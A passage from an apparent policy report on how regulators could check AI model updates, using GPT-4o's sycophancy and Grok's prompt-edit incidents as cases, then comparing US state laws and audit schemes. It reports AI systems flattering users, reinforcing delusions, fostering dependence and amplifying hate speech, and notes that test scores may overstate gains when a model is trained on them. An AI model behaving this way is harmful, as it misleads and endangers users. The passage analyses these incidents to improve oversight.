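OpenAI has since reported a large fall in sycophancy in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so the result on the fixed conversations may overstate the improvement. The figures from real users are more convincing, though preliminary, and some outside evidence supports them. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, mentions a study by the nonprofit lab Transluce. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol was less prone to make users overly dependent on it or to go along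 with possibly delusional beliefs. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users still find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's own five informal tests suggested otherwise.

OpenAI measured GPT-4o's score of 0.145 months after the rollback, which had removed a sudden worsening but restored a model that was still nearly three times as sycophantic as its successor on this test. Plaintiffs have filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The Journal also reported at least seven suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. These reports do not establish that the conversations caused the deaths, and Digital Trends does not tie them to the April update in particular.

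If an envelope compares each update only with the version before it, an existing fault can persist indefinitely. An envelope for GPT-4o would therefore have needed a fixed limit on sycophancy as well as a limit on how much each update could increase it.

OpenAI now tests more of the behavior it missed in April 2025. The safety results it published that October for an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, included a new test of emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI said its work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users, which may reveal problems that a fixed list of questions would miss.

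A developer can measure a behavior without letting the result block a release. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant on mental health and emotional reliance, but OpenAI released it despite reporting that it did slightly worse than the October version. The loss may have been too small to matter, but under an envelope OpenAI would have had to say beforehand how large a loss it would accept and whether it would compare the update with the August version, the October version or both.

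OpenAI also documents smaller updates more fully than it did in April 2025, when it barely announced the GPT-4o update. It published safety results for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists similar documents for October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This is real progress, but a document about a released model cannot show whether OpenAI has ever held back an update because of how the model behaved.

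### Grok in May: a prompt edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt on X without authorization. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim about attacks on white farmers, in replies to unrelated questions. When one user asked about a baseball player's salary, Grok answered by discussing the claim and an anti-apartheid song.

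xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, says that the person circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or explain how this had happened. It promised additional checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change.

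xAI did not say when the fault ended. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies about white genocide stopped within a few hours. On May 15, however, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and xAI reportedly blamed the same prompt change. If that is right, some of its effects lasted into a second day.

It was the second such incident in three months. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in February, Grok had instructions protecting Musk and Donald Trump from claims that they spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI. After xAI removed the instructions, Grok's answers about the two men remained milder than before. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also influencing Grok in other ways, such as further training. If so, the published prompts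 would show only part of what shapes Grok's answers.

### Grok in July: old instructions added by new code

Two months later, Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." This time xAI blamed a change to code that runs before a request reaches the model. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to that code accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt.

xAI removed instructions and reran the system to find which ones were responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines it identified. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. The result was that Grok amplified hateful posts in a thread when it should have declined to join in.

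xAI noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. The language model itself had not changed, and other services that used it were unaffected. xAI deleted the outdated instructions and tested the repaired system on simulations of the posts that had caused trouble. It also added monitoring and new checks before release, and said it would publish the revised prompt.

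xAI did not give that detailed explanation until late on Friday, July 11. On the evening of July 8, it said it was removing posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The next day, Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

The outdated code may not have been the only cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." The problem peaked on July 8, within a day of the code change, which supports xAI's explanation. But the public line encouraged the same kind of behavior as the old instructions, and according to The Decoder, xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt after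 the antisemitic posts.

xAI had begun publishing its prompts on GitHub in May, but this gave little protection here. The code added the old instructions while the system was running, so people reading the published prompt presumably would not have seen them.

### Later episodes and regulators' responses

Within days, xAI had to correct Grok again. When users asked Grok 4, its new model, for an opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject, although the published prompt did not tell it to. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier episode and called itself MechaHitler. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and links to the prompt changes the company published in response. A test run before the earlier episode could not have included the jokes Grok found, because they did not yet exist.

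After the July posts, Turkey blocked some access to Grok and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

Grok's problems continued into 2026. In January, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) concluded that Grok had enabled people to create and spread nonconsensual deepfakes widely, including images of children and teenagers. In March, X investigated another series of racist posts by Grok. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says that regulators worldwide were scrutinizing Grok more closely and restricting illegal and harmful content from it. Neither source links the harm to a particular update, so these episodes are poor tests of an envelope.

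### Would a change envelope have stopped them?

None of the three updates gave a model a dangerous capability, so they would not have triggered most safety frameworks, whose thresholds concern abilities such as building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The rollback triggers in the specimen envelope cover serious help with malware and excessive refusals, so they would not have caught these faults either.

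| Fault | What changed | Time live | Why it got through | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April | Post-training | About five days, until the rollback finished | No criterion covered sycophancy | A sycophancy limit, or a rule that testers' objections delay release |
| Grok, May | System prompt | A few hours or more; xAI gave no end time | Someone bypassed the review | Software that refuses to load an unapproved prompt |
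| Grok, July | Code that supplied instructions to the model | About 16 hours | The new code added old instructions unexpectedly | A check of the full text reaching the model |

An envelope would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update. In early 2025, a regulator would most likely have based its acceptance criteria on tests that OpenAI already used, and those tests did not detect the model's sycophancy. A regulator could have done better by requiring a test for every behavior that the Model Spec discourages, which would have covered sycophancy before anyone knew it would cause trouble.

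A limit on leakage would have helped little. OpenAI meant to change the model's personality in every kind of conversation, so almost any change would have fallen within the declared scope. The certificates described earlier also fail for open-ended answers, where sycophancy mostly appears. A regulator might have refused to approve such a vague class of update and required a full assessment. But a full assessment focused on severe harms could still have missed sycophancy, unless the assessors counted it as harmful manipulation.

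A slower release might have limited the damage. On the specimen's schedule, 1% of users would have received the update on Thursday and 10% on Friday and Saturday. OpenAI recognized the problem on Sunday, when everyone else would have received it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so 10% is still about 50 million people. OpenAI might also have taken longer to notice the problem, because fewer users would have been complaining.

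Fixed criteria could even have made the decision worse, because an update that met them all would have had a regulator's permission, making the testers' vague unease easier to dismiss. An envelope should therefore let testers delay an update that meets the criteria, but not approve one that fails them. OpenAI's promise to block launches on its testers' judgment is a good start, though an outsider would struggle to check whether the company had taken an objection seriously.

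The May change to Grok would have failed almost any test, since a few questions about baseball might have been enough to expose it. But the change bypassed xAI's existing review process, and an envelope would have been one more procedure to bypass. xAI needed a technical barrier, such as servers that load a prompt only after two people have approved that exact text. The specimen envelope gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of the weights, and it should also provide one of the system prompt. Neither measure would stop a change that the company's own leaders wanted, but if the envelope had legal force, they could at least face penalties for making it.

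An envelope could have stopped the July fault, but only if it covered the code around the model. xAI says that it tests each new language model before connecting it to Grok, then tests the combined system, including the prompt and tools. Its account does not make clear whether it ran those tests on the code change. Running full safety tests after every change to ordinary software would be slow and expensive. A cheaper check would record the full text the model receives for a few sample posts and compare it with the approved version. This would have revealed the extra instructions immediately, without anyone having to judge whether Grok's replies were acceptable.

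A staged release would also have helped more in July than in April. If xAI had used the new code for only 1% of requests during the first day, the fault would still have been limited to those requests when the company switched Grok off. However, Grok posts its replies publicly on X, so even one reply can reach a very large audience.

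## Who checks that an update was minor

OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be minor. The company was wrong, and nobody outside it could correct the mistake before the release. Any scheme that applies lighter rules to minor updates needs somebody to decide which updates are minor. Three American states have passed laws on modified frontier models, and all three leave that decision to the developer, at least at first. Most outside checks on the decision come after the update has reached users.

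### Two disputed releases

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. According to AllSides (2025), which reproduces the start of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI claimed that the model outperformed some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson explained the missing card by saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model."

The reply makes some sense, because a model can beat some of a company's products without being its best. But readers can't tell much about what is new in a model from its rank. For example, GPT-4.1 was more prone than GPT-4o to the emergent misalignment described earlier. A system card would probably not have included a test for this, since researchers had first reported the effect only two months before. Still, customers who fine-tuned the model had reason to care about the difference, whether or not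 GPT-4.1 was at the frontier.

For GPT-5.1, OpenAI later published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card with new results from its standard safety tests. An addendum takes less work than a full card and still gives outsiders results to compare with the previous version's.

The other dispute arose under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive said it was the company's first model to reach the High category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then broken the law. It said the framework called for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding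 its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and so had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

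The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about which safeguards it needed, and nobody claimed it was a minor update. But OpenAI interpreted its own rule and then judged its own model by that interpretation, as a developer can when it decides whether an update is minor. The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. A company can reasonably settle an ambiguity in its rules, but it should do so before it has a finished model that benefits from one of the readings.

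### What the laws require when a model changes

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a California law that requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

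SB 53 does not define "substantially modified." Each large developer must describe in its framework how it determines that a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The developer can revise that description and has 30 days to publish the revised framework with a justification. Read literally, this might let a developer narrow its definition, release an update under it the next day, and tell the public four weeks later. A court might well hold the developer to the published definition, but the text does not specify which version applies.

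The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an update can bring a model under the law. For example, if a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and then 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model would become a frontier model. New tools and longer reasoning do not add to the count. It is also unclear whether they modify the model in the law's sense, unless the developer's framework says they do.

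California's legislature had earlier tried a numerical test. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the final version of the vetoed SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned model as a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold. An auditor with the training records could have checked compliance quickly, but the rule would not have covered the small fine-tunes that can remove a model's refusals. The vaguer wording in SB 53 can cover them if the developer chooses to count them.

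New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in force from January 1, 2027, uses the same phrase about modified versions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, says the act "harmonizes directly" with existing rules. One difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. This could matter a good deal for updates, because the office could presumably define what counts as a substantial modification, or at least give examples.

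The act does not cover everyone who can make a model more capable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. A company that put somebody else's model in a much better scaffold would therefore not have to file a report.

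Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It repeats California's wording on modified models and also requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they apply that wording. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. For that year, Illinois seems to require reports on substantial modifications without requiring the framework that explains which ones are substantial. Developers that already have a framework for California can use its definition in the meantime.

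A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, goes further toward self-certification. It waives certain requirements if the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the model and one it has already evaluated. This resembles the European code's "similarly safe or safer" status, but the waiver clause does not mention the benchmarks and margins of error that the code attaches to the comparison.

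| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
| Who decides whether a change is substantial | The developer | The developer, unless the new office makes a rule | The developer |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
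| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The New York figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, which reports that the legislature cut them from $10 million and $30 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois figures.

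In California, a developer that sincerely called a substantial update minor could still be penalized for not publishing the required report. SB 53 excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for a missing report. The Attorney General would first have to show that the update was substantial, and the main evidence would be a definition that the developer wrote. The penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models must also publish the basic report.

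These sums are too small to deter a company that is in a hurry. The smallest developer that California can fine takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If that developer expected a full assessment to delay a profitable update by a month, it could make much more by skipping the assessment and paying the fine. Bad publicity, or the prospect of several violations from one release, may deter it more.

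### Which outside checks would see the update

SB 53 originally provided for independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the remaining enforcement as more "trust" than "verify." The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

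Employees would often be the first to know that an update had the wrong label. SB 53 forbids developers to punish a covered employee who reports a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The person who ran the dangerous-capability tests would probably qualify, but an engineer who trained the update and noticed that it was much better at hacking might not.

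The Attorney General can also investigate after something goes wrong. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that he announced an investigation into the break-in by OpenAI's models, which was already national news. He would have much less reason to look into an update wrongly labeled minor that had caused no visible harm.

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim. The Carnegie report says California still has to decide how detailed a company's framework should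 be. This matters for updates because the Attorney General can do little with a company's promise to report "significant" changes, but could enforce a promise to report whenever a dangerous-capability score rises by more than its margin of error.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. Finding independent auditors may be difficult. According to the report's list of contributors, since working on it one writer has joined Anthropic, another California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. If companies and regulators are hiring from the same small group, few qualified people will have no ties to either.

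The table compares when each of five outside checks would reach an update that the developer had labeled minor. The timings are inferred from how each check works.

| Check | When it would see the update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit in Illinois, from 2028 | After release, possibly by more than a year | The auditor applies the developer's own definition |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Before release, if they can see the release schedule | Their access depends on their agreement with the company |
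| California's auditor registry | Never, by itself | Somebody still has to hire an auditor |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Probably after release, if at all | The accord is voluntary |
| EU AI Office | Usually after release | The office may not know that there is anything to ask about |

Illinois is the first state to require an annual audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. To protect the auditor's independence, the statute bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

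The auditor has to describe material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, which should include the way it classifies updates. But the audit concerns compliance, so if a developer's framework defines only a new pre-training run as a substantial modification, and the developer follows that framework, the auditor may have nothing to report. Audits are also a year apart. A developer that updates its model twice a month would release 24 updates between audits, and it might already have replaced a mislabeled version by the time anyone read about it.

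**Embedded evaluators.** An outside evaluator working inside the company could read the test results while the developer was still deciding how to label the update. This is the only one of the five checks that would routinely come early enough to prevent a mistake. To be a real check, the evaluator must be able to see every planned update, not only those a manager forwards, and have the power to delay an update and publish a disagreement. Evaluators who work beside a team every day may come to share its view of what is routine. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report shows that outsiders can use confidential material and still disagree in public. However, that review covered a finished analysis, and an evaluator trying to stop next week's release will face much more pressure.

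A registry of auditors can help a developer or regulator find a competent auditor, and it might make it harder to hire an incompetent one, but it does not check updates. An auditor under a voluntary accord could in principle examine updates before release, but a company that disliked the auditor's questions could presumably withdraw. It would be most tempted to do so over an update it was eager to ship.

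**The AI Office** has the strongest powers of the five. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can act through the office to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times what an American state could seek for one violation.

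If a developer that follows the code decides that an update is immaterial, the office may not hear about it until the next six-month report. The office has a forecast of the techniques the developer will use, so it could ask in advance about a planned round of post-training. It can also demand information at any time, but it has to suspect something first.

### Sampling after release or review before it

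A regulator could check whether updates labeled minor really were minor by closely examining a random sample of past updates. Sampling does not delay any updates, including safety fixes, and it lets the reviewer use evidence from real customers, which is how OpenAI discovered the fault in GPT-4o. The developer also cannot prepare special files for the sampled updates, because it does not know in advance which ones the regulator will pick.

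The main weakness is that a small sample can easily miss mislabeled updates. Suppose a developer releases 24 updates in a year and mislabels two of them. A regulator that examines six at random has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Examining 12 raises the chance to 76%. If only one update is mislabeled, a sample of six has a 75% chance of missing it. The regulator could improve these odds by examining more of the updates that changed a safeguard or whose capability scores came close to an alert level.

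Sampling also requires a complete list of updates, and developers' public changelogs have too many gaps to serve as one. The developer would have to log every update before release, with its label, the reason for the label, and digital fingerprints of the weights and the system prompt. It would also have to keep the old weights so the regulator could run both versions on the same tests. An update missing from the log should count as a violation in itself. Otherwise the easiest way to keep a doubtful update out of the sample would be to leave it out of the log.

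The case for review before release is that some harm cannot be undone. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon, a regulator that discovers six months later that the update was wrongly labeled minor can do little but fine the company. With early review, the developer also has to justify the label while it still wants the regulator's approval, so the regulator doesn't have to prove a violation afterward.

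Such a review could be much shorter than a full assessment, because the reviewer would only have to decide whether the update was labelled correctly. The five developers in The Future Society's study published about 108 changelogs a year between them. If reviewing each one took two working days, the reviews would take 216 days, or roughly one person's working year. That is a small workload, although a real agency would need several people with different expertise, and the reviews would delay every routine update by two working days.

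But in two days a reviewer can only read the developer's evidence, not produce their own. In April 2025, a reviewer of GPT-4o would have seen the same good scores and the same unease among testers that OpenAI's staff saw before they approved the release. A reviewer with no commercial interest might have given that unease more weight, but might also have lacked the experience to understand it.

Review before release is therefore worth the delay for updates that could do irreversible or very severe damage: those that publish weights, weaken a safeguard on a model past a capability threshold, or bring a model close to the next threshold. Sampling is adequate for most of the others, provided that the penalty for being caught is large enough to deter mislabeling. A 45% chance of a $1 million fine is an expected cost of $450,000, which the smallest developer covered by California's penalties earns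 in about eight hours. A regulator could instead require a developer that mislabeled an update to submit every update for review before release during the following year, which would be a far greater burden than the fine for a company that ships twice a month.
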